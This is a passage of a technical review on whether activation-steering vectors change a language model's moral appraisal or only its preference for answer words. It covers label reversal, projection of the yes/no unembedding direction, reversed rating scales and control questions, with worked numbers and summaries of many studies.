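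| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy transferred in both directions. Refusal fell when Raj subtracted the vector but did not rise when Raj added it. Hallucination rose slightly either way, which looks more like disruption than control.

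This was hard to predict from the two-choice results. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, the vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12 points on average. Three kinds of control vector each moved it by less than 2 points on average in every model: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the steering vectors did. These controls show that the vector's direction matters, but not that it represents the behaviour in a form the model uses when it writes freely.

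The contrast is clearest for hallucination. When the models chose between two answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, the same vectors worked as intended in seven of eight cases. The effect therefore carried over to new questions but not to free-text answers. The vectors may have changed how the models choose between listed answers without changing what they write in their own words. The free-text results are noisier, though. No one checked the judge's scores against human ratings, and Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to stop writing, so Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of matched answers.

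Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, had already found this problem with a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They asked a steered Llama 2 model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. It chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given two lettered options, but when asked without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

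They then measured how likely the model was to produce pre-written replies to 50 open-ended prompts. Among the quarter of replies where the unsteered model least favoured the target behaviour, the corrigibility vector lowered the normalised log-likelihood of uncooperative replies by 0.04, but also that of cooperative ones by 0.01. A vector for preferring immediate rewards also lowered the likelihood of both replies that showed the target behaviour and replies that didn't. A multiple-choice score doesn't show this because it only compares two answers, so it improves whenever the likelihood of the unwanted answer falls more.

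A single free-text answer can also hide an effect of steering. When Pres and colleagues steered the model towards immediate rewards, its answer was still to wait a year for a better car. But at the word that determined the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have favoured the immediate reward. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words at that point.

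Im and Li did not test whether a multiple-choice vector transfers to free text, because they built new vectors from full written answers. These vectors changed free-text answers for all seven behaviours they tested, but the results are more useful as a guide to which behaviours are hard to steer. On a ten-point scale, the gap between adding and subtracting the vector was 2.28 points for corrigibility but only 0.4 for refusal. In multiple choice, their refusal vector had moved the probability of the refusing answer between 23 and 88 per cent, at a strength tuned for the purpose. If even a vector built from free text barely affects refusal in free text, Raj's weak result for refusal need not mean that the original vector only favoured an answer option.

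Steering also changes style, which makes free text harder to score. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 behaviours, including willingness to use physical force, and compared the answers on 15 features of style and argument. The change was significant in 424 of 495 tests. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94 per cent of the relevant tests and more contradictory in 91 per cent. A judge could mistake a vaguer answer about the clerk for a more lenient one.

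Adarsh and colleagues could often reverse such a change by adding a second vector for the affected feature. This worked in 93 per cent of cases for evaluative language, and the models usually kept the same preference between the two original options. A moral study could use the same method to return evaluative language to its unsteered level. If the verdict stayed changed, a bias towards words like "wrong" and "bad" would be a less likely explanation. If the verdict reverted, the result would be harder to interpret, since a vector for evaluative language may also contain part of the evaluation.

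## Whether the effect reverses when the labels are reversed

A vector that shifts yes/no answers, ratings and free text may still only make harsh-sounding words more likely. Label reversal checks this by asking the model about the clerk twice with the same vector, once so that "yes" condemns the act and once so that "yes" excuses it.

### Separating the concept part from the word part

The clerk example has already split one shift into a changed appraisal and a preference for "yes". In general, let N be the change that steering causes in the logit gap of "yes" over "no" when "yes" means wrong, and let R be the change when "yes" means acceptable. Suppose steering has a concept part c, which pushes towards condemning the act, and a word part w, which pushes towards "yes" whatever it means. Then

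N = w + c

R = w − c

and solving for the two parts gives

c = (N − R)/2

w = (N + R)/2

If N is 2.4 and R is 1.6, the concept part is 0.4 and the word part is 2.0. A researcher who only asked whether the act was wrong would see a shift of 2.4 and might attribute all of it to the model's appraisal, even though five sixths of it is a preference for "yes". If R were −1.6 instead, the concept part would be 2.0 and the word part 0.4.

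As before, the calculation assumes that the two parts add up and are equally strong in both versions. Unequal strength is the bigger worry when the concept part is small. Suppose the vector only favours "yes", but adds 2.4 to the gap in one version and 1.6 in the other. The formula then gives a concept part of 0.4, when the true value is zero. Researchers can guard against this by asking each version in several wordings and disregarding any concept part smaller than the differences in results between wordings.

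An early experiment on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters suggests that steering's effect can be much stronger on one version of a statement than on its reverse. The researchers steered the models on statements about harming one person for the greater good, then recast each statement as one about inaction. One original statement was that it is permissible to humiliate someone publicly if that would stop him from harming countless innocents. The recast version was that it is necessary to risk that harm rather than humiliate him. Anyone who accepts one statement should reject the other. Steering had little effect on Llama 3.3's answers to the original statements and more effect on its answers to the recast ones. The researchers recorded the largest change in each answer, whatever its direction, so their results can't be split into a concept part and a word part.

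The unsteered model must also follow the reversed version. Suppose it does so for a share q of the scenarios and otherwise answers as if the labels had not been reversed. The formula then returns qc instead of c and adds the remaining (1 − q)c to the word part. At q = 0.7, 30% of a real change in appraisal would look like a preference for "yes". Researchers can check whether the model follows the reversed version by using obvious cases, such as a clerk who robs a customer at knifepoint and a clerk who counts the till and goes home.

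### Effects that reverse without a changed appraisal

Some vectors would pass this test without making the model any harsher. For example, a vector might make the model less confident in every answer, shrinking every gap by a third. In the clerk example, the unsteered model favours "acceptable" over "wrong" by 0.9, so this vector would move it 0.3 towards "wrong", whichever word expresses that verdict. N would then be 0.3 and R would be −0.3, which counts as a pure concept effect under the formula.

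A vector that strengthens whichever answer the model already favours would pass for the same reason. Yu, Li and colleagues found this behaviour in vectors meant to favour correct answers. The test can detect it by including both scenarios that the unsteered model rates as wrong and scenarios that it rates as acceptable. If the model favours "wrong" by 3.0 for some act of cruelty, a vector that shrinks every gap by a third has a concept part of −1.0 for that act and +0.3 for the clerk. A harsher appraisal would make both numbers positive.

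The wording of the question can also distort the result. A vector tied to the word "wrong" might make the model agree with any question that contains it, such as "Was it wrong?", without affecting its answer to "Was it acceptable?" If N were then 2.0 and R were 0, the formula would give a concept part of 1.0, even though the vector had acted only through the word. A safer design names both verdicts in every prompt and reverses only the code, so that "yes" means "wrong" in half the trials and "acceptable" in the other half. However, an arbitrary code is harder for models to follow.

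### One-word flips in unsteered models

Huang shows how much of an unsteered answer can depend on its form. The main test changes a single word, asking "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action in one prompt and "Do you OPPOSE" it in the other. The arithmetic is the same as above, with probabilities in place of logits:

stance = P(yes to "approve") − P(yes to "oppose")

pull towards "yes" = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

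A consistent model has a pull of zero, because its two probabilities add up to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Its two probabilities added up to 0.09 on average, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. By swapping the printed order of the two words, Huang split this into a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a pull of 0.21 towards the option printed last.

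A model that says "no" to both questions might be neutral. Huang's best evidence against this is that the pull toward "no" fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no" in the same pair of questions. But a steering vector that made a model less willing to take sides would still make "no" more likely on both questions, and the formula would count this as a preference for the word.

Another bias appears when letters replace the words. In this version, "A" means yes and "B" means no, or the reverse, and Huang varied the question, the letter code and the printed order independently. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had looked almost unbiased in the yes/no test, with an overall pull of −0.08. With letters, it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever letter meant yes, whether yes meant approving or opposing. Huang calls this bias verdict attachment. It appeared in all 15 combinations of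 five label sets and three reasoning settings, with values from 0.16 to 0.42.

Whether the effect follows the verdict depends on the question's wording, however. When Huang replaced the one-word flip with two fully reworded questions, Luna's pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. "Approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites for the model, so a steering study should reverse its question in more than one way.

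These biases show mainly on dilemmas where the model is nearly undecided. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had almost no bias towards either word, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, and its average bias was small even though it had two large biases in opposite directions. A steering study that counts answers could miss an effect on the answer words in the same way. Logits are more sensitive because they can change when the answer doesn't.

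The stance that remains after these pulls cancel seems meaningful, because across the dilemmas it had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance the same models expressed in free text.

### Applying the design to a steering vector

The letter design can be used unchanged on steered models. The researcher measures how much steering changes the gap of "A" over "B" in each version of the prompt. The numbers below are invented for the clerk example and averaged over the two printed orders.

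| Question | Meaning of "A" | Change in the gap of "A" over "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong? | Yes | +1.8 |
| Was it wrong? | No | −1.2 |
| Was it acceptable? | Yes | +0.6 |
| Was it acceptable? | No | 0.0 |

Each effect is an average of the four numbers, with a minus sign wherever "A" stands for the opposite of what the effect favours:

- The concept part is (1.8 + 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.0)/4 = 0.6, because "A" condemns the act only in the top and bottom rows.
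- The pull towards affirming is (1.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.0)/4 = 0.9.
- The pull towards the letter "A" is (1.8 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.0)/4 = 0.3.

Balancing the letters, as Tan and colleagues did when they built their vectors, removes only the pull towards "A". If the letters were balanced but the only question was "Was it wrong?", the shift would be 1.5, two and a half times the concept part.

### A steering effect that stayed with the label

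*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies the reversal arithmetic to real steering vectors, though not moral ones. These vectors make a model do a small language task, such as translating a word into Spanish. They are computed from the average output of a few attention heads while the model sees worked examples. The researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the assignment.

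| Model | Part that follows the correct answer | Part that stays with the label | Unsteered model follows the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.32 | −1.09 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.25 | +0.23 | 70% |

In Qwen, steering therefore moved the gap towards the same label under both assignments, by about 1.4 in one and 0.8 in the other. In both models, the part of the effect that follows the correct answer is negative, which means the vectors moved the gap slightly away from the answer they were supposed to produce. This negative effect grew in both models when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs that the model solved under both assignments, so Llama's lower accuracy with the code doesn't explain it.

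This result may not carry over to moral vectors. A vector that makes a model write Spanish might act on how the model produces words, and an arbitrary label has no Spanish translation. A moral appraisal, however, should affect the answer whichever labels are used.

An intervention by Shih and colleagues also passed a similar test. They trained a model to track the state of a small puzzle and write it down after every move. Then they changed the model's internal record of the current state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. When the researchers swapped the next move for a different one, the result changed to match. Similarly, if steering changes a model's appraisal, the new appraisal should persist when the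 answer code is changed, and the answer word should change to match the new code.

### The reply inversion task

The best example of a direction that follows meaning comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares two directions in chat models. The harmfulness direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, recorded at the last token of the request. The refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from those it accepts. The two are almost unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. Refusals alone therefore can't show which direction, if either, represents harm.

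The reply inversion task separates a change in moral appraisal from a change in answer words. The model receives a user's request, such as to make a cake, and must answer "Certainly" if fulfilling it could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply, but here it means the request is harmful.

On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The refusal result is weak by itself because the answer was already "No" without steering. Harmful requests provide a better test, since the unsteered model answers "Certainly". According to Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", the answer the model gives for harmless requests. If the refusal direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

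A preference for the word "Certainly" can't explain the harmfulness direction's effect either. That preference would have made the model more willing to help with ordinary requests, but the direction made it refuse them. The task has no version with the code swapped, where "Certainly" means harmless, so the direction might just make the model agree with any question about harm.

In a discussion of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words the model uses to refuse. The researcher added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", a model steered along this direction may ignore the question and decline, or still say something like "No".

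Where researchers record activations also seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the full prompt, after the tokens added by the chat format, grouped by whether the model would refuse. Shi's verdict direction and the vectors of Liga and Yu came from the point where the model is about to answer, so they could resemble the refusal direction more than the harmfulness direction. Vectors recorded at the end of the scenario, before any question, would be better candidates for changing the model's appraisal. But even the harmfulness direction concerns what a request might lead to, which is narrower than whether an act was wrong.

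### Reversed rating scales

Researchers can reverse a rating scale in the same way. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas gave six open models a moral questionnaire in Norwegian, with ratings from 1 to 6. The strongest agreement or relevance was 6 in the forward version and 1 in the reversed version. They converted each rating d from the reversed version to 7 − d, so that a model that answered according to the meaning of the numbers would get the same scores in both versions.

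The questionnaire contains two items that test attention, one that a careful respondent rates low and another they rate high. Qwen3-8B had a 99 per cent chance of passing both on the forward scale, but only 30 per cent on the reversed scale. It seems to have responded more to the digits than to their labels. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed in both directions, and the other three models failed even on the forward scale. The average scores of those three looked quite human, but only because the Norwegian average happens to be near the middle of the scale, where indifferent answers also fall.

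The direction of the scale affected the scores even of the models that passed. Andersen and Dichas measured the squared distance between each model's scores and the Norwegian average, adjusted for how much people vary. The distance was 5.42 on the forward scale and 2.80 on the reversed one for Gemma 4, and 8.98 and 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. They therefore averaged each model's forward and reversed scores. If the true score is a, and a pull towards high digits adds b, the forward score is a + b and the converted reversed score is a − b, so the average is a. This works only if the pull is equally strong on both scales, and Andersen and Dichas don't claim that the midpoint is closer to the truth than either score.

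Telling Qwen3-8B that it was a typical Norwegian taking part in a survey raised its chance of passing the attention check on the reversed scale from 30 to about 98 per cent. A steering vector might also change whether a model follows a reversed scale, so researchers should repeat the check with the vector in place.

Andersen and Dichas ran their own steering experiments only on the forward scale. They built each vector from one pair of contrasting sentences and added it at layer 15. The table gives Gemma 4's scores with a vector for loyalty as opposed to betrayal. Each score is the sum of six ratings, so it can range from 6 to 36.

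| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Vector added | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Vector subtracted | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the high scores and raised the low ones, so steering mostly flattened the differences between the foundations. Adding it raised loyalty by 5.7 points but raised authority and purity even more, so scoring only loyalty would have made the steering look successful. Subtracting it should have lowered loyalty but raised it slightly.

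In Qwen3-14B, two other vectors pushed the scores down to about 8.8 and 7.0, so nearly every rating was a 1. Reversing the scale would test whether the vectors simply favour the digit 1. If so, the converted scores would be about 33 and 35, close to the maximum. If the vectors instead made the model appraise every foundation as unimportant, the converted scores would stay near the minimum.

### Unrelated yes/no questions

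The control with unrelated questions is another way to estimate how much of the effect is only a change in answer words. It comes from research on introspection, in which researchers add a vector for a concept such as bread and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. A "yes" is weak evidence that the model noticed if the vector makes "yes" more likely on every question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on Claude Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Steering did not make "yes" more common, although very strong steering made the answers incoherent.

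In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the control with 20 questions and 15,000 steered trials per model. They too found little bias towards "yes", except on questions that copied the format of the introspection test. At one setting, Qwen3-235B answered that it could feel its hands in 29 per cent of trials and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent.

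Without steering, Qwen answered "yes" to two of the 20 questions. With steering, it answered "yes" to those two only 54 and 52 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B answered "yes" to one question without steering, and with steering it did so only 30 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without steering, so the baseline is uncertain, but the pattern looks more like lost confidence than a preference for "yes".

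Smaller models do worse on this control. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* describes tests on Mistral 22B and on Qwen and Llama models with as few as half a billion parameters. Answers to unrelated questions shifted towards "yes" in the same pattern as answers to the introspection question, and the post attributes most of the apparent introspection to noise. Most moral steering experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the reassuring result from Opus 4.1 may not apply to them.

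*Introspection or entropy* compares the shift in logits on a factual question with the shift on the question of interest, using the same vector, layer and strength. For the clerk, "yes" should be the right answer to half the factual questions. A researcher could ask whether the clerk took money from the till (yes) and whether the clerk set fire to the shop (no). If steering moves both answers towards "yes" by about 2.0, this confirms the word part of 2.0 from the reversal arithmetic. If the fire question moves towards "yes" and the till question towards "no", the vector is making the model less certain, and the concept part of 0.4 may come from this uncertainty instead.

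## Whether the effect remains when the direct route to the answer words is removed

Label reversal only works if the model can follow the reversed question or code. Researchers can instead keep the prompt unchanged and remove the part of the steering vector that directly makes one answer word more likely than the other. If the verdict still shifts, the direct route can't fully explain the shift.

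### Projecting out the answer words

For a yes/no question, let g be the unembedding row for "yes" minus the row for "no", with the final normalisation's multipliers included. Any steering vector v consists of a part along g and a part at right angles to it. The test keeps only the second part:

v′ = v − [(v·g) / (g·g)] g

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, with g = (0.6, 0.8) and the steering vector v = (2, 1). Then v·g = 2.0 and g·g = 1, so removing the part of v along g leaves v′ = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). If the steering strength and the normalisation scale are both 1, v adds 2.0 directly to the gap between "yes" and "no", but v′ adds nothing directly, because v′·g = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. With the scale fixed, any shift v′ causes must come from later layers responding to it.

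In this example v loses more than half its length, but real vectors usually lose much less. A vector whose cosine with g is 0.3, for example, keeps 95 per cent of its length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector for analogies that made a model repeat "Imagine" endlessly at high strength. Projecting out the problematic words shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 per cent and left its effect at ordinary strengths about the same. The paper takes the small loss of length as evidence that the vector mostly concerns meaning. The steering that remained after projection is better evidence than the length, which is a poor guide because the removed part, however short, produces the vector's whole direct effect on those words.

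Wu and colleagues ran this test on their vectors for switching between software tools by projecting out the output directions for all 15 tool names. At the middle layers where steering most outperformed a vector that only promoted the tool's name, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched. This is expected because no later layer can respond, and it confirms that the projection removes what it should. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering whether a model uses a tool at all depends on depth in a similar way.

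### Two versions of the same event

Konrad and colleagues applied the projection to moral verdicts. They changed the verdict by rewriting the scenario rather than adding a steering vector, then removed or swapped parts of the activations to find out which parts accounted for the change.

The researchers took 50 events from the manga *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. In one sympathetic version, a man explains why he must destroy most of the world to save his people. In the condemning version of the same event, the narrator is a refugee boy killed in the attack. For each event, they measured the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" at the last prompt token and subtracted the condemning version's gap from the sympathetic version's. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-4B.

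| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards "Yes" | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Best accuracy of a classifier that reads the framing | 92% | 97% |

The base model's activations show which version it has read, but the version doesn't affect its answers. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction training taught the model to use information it already had. Another possible explanation is that the base model gives much the same yes/no answer to any story.

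The chat model's shifts vary widely around their average, with a median of 6.83. In 15 of the 17 dilemmas that shifted the other way, the sympathetic version was a wrongdoer's own account of the wrong. The shift was still 10.78 in a set of ten dilemmas whose two versions were matched for style, length and emotional vocabulary. Replacing the characters' names in 40 other dilemmas reduced the shift from 8.96 to 6.19. However, the two versions often report different facts, so a different verdict may be reasonable.

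To find which directions in the activations the shift depended on, the researchers took the differences between the sympathetic and condemning activations at the last prompt token. They removed the four directions that captured most of the variation in these differences from the residual stream at one layer. They then repeated the removal after making the four directions orthogonal to the yes/no direction. The table gives the fraction by which each removal shrank the shift in the 34-layer chat model.

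| Directions removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no direction alone | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Four framing directions | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Framing directions made orthogonal to yes/no | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Largest of 20 random sets of four | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

At layer 20, removing the orthogonal framing directions eliminates most of the shift, while removing the yes/no direction reduces it no more than removing the most damaging random set of directions. By layer 28, the yes/no direction matters more. The middle layers therefore seem to hold information about the framing that later layers convert into an answer.

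A swapping experiment supports this. Copying the last-token activation at layer 20 from the run on the condemning version into the run on the sympathetic version reproduced 89% of the difference between the two answers. Copying in the other direction reproduced 52%. The chat model tends to condemn by default, which may explain why it was easier to push toward condemnation.

In the table, removing the yes/no direction at layer 25 shrinks the shift by a fraction of 0.65, and removing the orthogonal directions shrinks it by 0.82. These fractions add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. The two removals must disrupt some of the same processing, so the 0.82 doesn't imply that only 0.18 of the shift used the direct route. Konrad and colleagues define the yes/no direction from the unembedding alone. Unless they folded in the multipliers of the final normalisation, their "orthogonal"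 directions could still have a small direct effect on the answer.

Removing a direction and adding one can also give very different results. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier project on the same model, used 40 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan*. Adding a vector along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the gap between the two versions' verdicts. A model can depend on framing information that a single added vector does not reproduce.

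### Alignment with evaluative words

Konrad and colleagues also measured the cosine between the average framing difference and the yes/no direction at every layer. In the chat model, the cosine stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22 and peaked at 0.31 at layer 25. In the base model, it never exceeded about 0.05.

The researchers repeated the measurement with other word pairs, taking the largest absolute cosine at any layer. In the chat model, nine evaluative pairs averaged 0.16, and five neutral pairs, such as "cat/dog" and "red/blue", averaged 0.04. In the base model, the evaluative pairs averaged 0.04 and the neutral pairs 0.03. The researchers infer that the framing affects a broad set of evaluative words, not just "Yes" and "No".

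The individual pairs make this less convincing. The capitalised and lowercase versions of yes/no scored 0.31 and 0.29, and without them the evaluative average falls to 0.12. "Good/bad" and "right/wrong" both scored 0.09 and "justified/unjustified" scored 0.07, not far above "north/south" at 0.05. The unembedding rows for "Yes" and "True" may also be similar, in which case alignment with one pair would produce alignment with the other.

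Geometric alignment doesn't show that the aligned part causes the verdict. Among the ten chat models the researchers tested, for example, Llama-3.1-8B had a peak cosine of 0.25, not much lower than Gemma-3-4B's 0.31, but its average shift was only 3.60.

Better evidence of cause comes from an experiment on ten attention heads around layers 23 to 25. The researchers chose these heads because the framing made their output point towards "Yes". Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4.

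A control tested whether the alignment came from positive and negative tone. It used 30 pairs of descriptions of food, music, places and weather, each pair giving a favourable and an unfavourable account of the same experience. The difference between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions had a cosine of only 0.02 with the yes/no direction at layer 25, and the cosine peaked at 0.14 at layer 32. When the prompt asked "Are these actions justified?" about the descriptions, the cosine at layer 25 was −0.007.

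So ordinary sentiment does not produce the alignment found at layer 25. But a description of the weather contains no action to justify, so the moral question may have had no sensible answer. The control also can't rule out a general effect on evaluation, because it leaves out other norms, such as manners and prudence, for which Liga and colleagues found the same heads involved as in moral cases.

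### The crowded decision token

Konrad and colleagues took their framing directions at the last prompt token, as most researchers do with moral steering vectors. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use at the decision token, here the control token where the chat format hands over to the model's answer. The measure is the participation ratio:

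effective dimensions = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal direction. The ratio would be 10 if ten directions had equal variance and the rest had none, and about 1.2 if one of those ten had 90 per cent of the variance.

| Model | Decision token | Content positions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | above 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | above 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | above 35 |
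| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | not given |

The residual stream has thousands of dimensions in all these models, but at the decision token most of the variation falls within 8 to 15 dimensions. Some of that variation has to reflect the coming answer. If the two sets of prompts used to build a vector lead to different answers, their average difference at this token will probably include the difference between the answers, which will make up a larger share of the vector because so few other dimensions vary.

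Unrelated directions also overlap by chance in such a small space. Reblitz-Richardson showed this with three moral directions built from different datasets, each of which should overlap strongly with the space spanned by the other two. At content positions in OLMo-3, the overlap was 0.52 to 0.64, while 95 per cent of comparable random directions overlapped by less than about 0.27. At the decision token, the overlap was 0.40 to 0.47 and the same threshold for random directions was 0.56, so the moral directions overlapped no more than random ones could by chance. Measuring how much of a vector is "moral" is therefore uninformative at that position.

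The same overlap complicates the projection test. Removing a yes/no direction estimated from activations at the decision token could also remove part of an appraisal represented in a similar direction. Defining the yes/no direction from the unembedding avoids estimating it from these mixed activations, but the steering vector would still come from them.

These measurements also weaken Konrad and colleagues' random controls. Four random directions in Gemma-3-4B's 2,560-dimensional stream contain on average 0.16 per cent of a vector's squared length. If the activations varied equally along ten directions, any four of those would contain 40 per cent of the variance. Removing four directions the model uses at that token, for almost any purpose, might therefore do far more damage than removing four random ones. Reblitz-Richardson did not measure Gemma's activations, but a fairer control would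 draw random directions with the same pattern of variance as those activations.

Even when there are few effective dimensions, the model may still use the others. In OLMo-3, the direction for refusal, which is largely separate from the one for judgment, has unusually low variance at the decision token. An appraisal could also be encoded in a low-variance direction. Conversely, a direction that predicts the verdict may not be necessary for it. Reblitz-Richardson built a judgment direction from activations that preceded approving and disapproving answers. Removing it at layer 16 changed accuracy on moral questions from 74 to 76 per cent.

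### Steering only the scenario

Researchers can remove the direct route more cleanly by adding the vector only at the tokens that describe the scenario. The model computes its first answer word from the residual stream at the decision token, so a vector added at "takes £10 from the till" can affect the verdict only if attention heads in later layers carry information from the steered tokens to the decision token. Researchers don't have to choose which answer words to project out, and the result doesn't depend on holding the normalisation scale fixed.

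This method also makes label reversal more reliable, provided the question comes after the scenario. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the steered activations for the scenario are identical whether the next sentence is "Was it wrong?" or "Was it acceptable?". Steering at the last token lacks this advantage because the activations there already depend on the question, and the vector may interact with its wording.

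A prompt about two people would allow a stricter test. Suppose the clerk hides the theft of £10 and a second clerk leaves work ten minutes early. If the researcher steers only the tokens about the first clerk, a changed appraisal should mainly affect the verdict on that clerk, whereas a general preference for the word "wrong" should affect both.

The main moral steering experiments described so far steered either the last prompt token or every token, including the one where the model begins its answer, so they don't isolate the effect of steering only the scenario.

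There is some evidence that moral information from the text can reach the decision. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched prompts, but only along 16 directions that captured the contrast between moral and neutral text. This produced 66 per cent as much movement along the model's internal judgment direction as a full swap did, while random directions had almost no effect. This result does not show whether the model's answers changed.

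Konrad and colleagues' swaps suggest that much of the framing information had reached the last token by layer 20 of 34, so steering the scenario tokens after that layer might fail even if the vector represents a real appraisal. Steering many tokens also increases the total perturbation, so random vectors should be added at the same tokens for comparison. Projecting out the yes/no direction is still worthwhile because attention heads can copy an answer preference from the scenario tokens to the last token.

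### Later layers can rebuild the answer

An effect that remains after projection need not come from a changed appraisal. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a later layer adds 1.5g to the stream whenever the stream has a component of 1 along (0.8, −0.6). The original vector shifts the gap by 2.0 through its part along g and by another 1.5 through the later layer, for a total of 3.5. The projected vector still shifts it by 1.5, so 43 per cent of the effect remains, even though the later layer makes "yes" more likely by the same amount whatever the clerk did.

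Something like this probably happens in real models. Konrad and colleagues found heads that write towards "Yes", and some of these come after layers where the framing information was nearly orthogonal to the "Yes" direction. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors added at most layers of Llama-3.1-8B produced similar shifts at the final layer, as they had in Qwen. Later layers can therefore turn different interventions into a similar output bias.

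Removing one yes/no direction may also not be enough. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared activations for the same input under different answer instructions. The differences fell mostly within a subspace with a median of eight dimensions. They also trained a linear readout to identify correct answers when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?". Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.815 on that question and 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. Removing the subspace from the readout raised the AUROC on the "incorrect" question to 0.802.

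The problem arose late in the network. Halfway through, the readout scored 0.78 to 0.79 on the ordinary question, the negated question and a version where "No" meant correct. Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.81 on the ordinary question but about 0.64 on the other two. A moral vector recorded in the middle layers should therefore contain less of the signal for the answer word than one recorded near the end. However, these experiments tested correctness, logical entailment and safety, not moral verdicts.

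In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of shortcuts. They built vectors from instructions to take or avoid risk in two gambling tasks, then projected out 12 directions for things such as large quantities, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items. This left 32 per cent of the vectors' effect on the models' gambles. In the card task, a direction that only contrasted turning over many cards with turning over few had moved choices about one and a half times as much as the instruction to take risks. For a moral vector, similar shortcuts might include a preference for high numbers or a tendency to agree.

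Later layers can rebuild the answer directions after they are removed from the steering vector, so a stricter test removes them from the activations at those layers instead. Kocielnik and colleagues tried both methods on questionnaire answers. When they removed the 12 answer directions from the vectors, about 65 per cent of the steering effect remained. When they removed them from the activations at every layer and token, the median effect fell to slightly below zero, whereas removing 12 random directions left 99 per cent of the effect. But removing the answer directions also changed the unsteered answers, so the effect may have disappeared only because the model could no longer answer normally.

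When a model gives a yes/no verdict, even a real change in its appraisal has to reach the answer through the yes/no direction. Removing that direction everywhere would therefore eliminate the effect whether steering changed the appraisal or only the answer words. Removing it only from the steering vector could also eliminate a real effect if the model stores its appraisal along the same direction.

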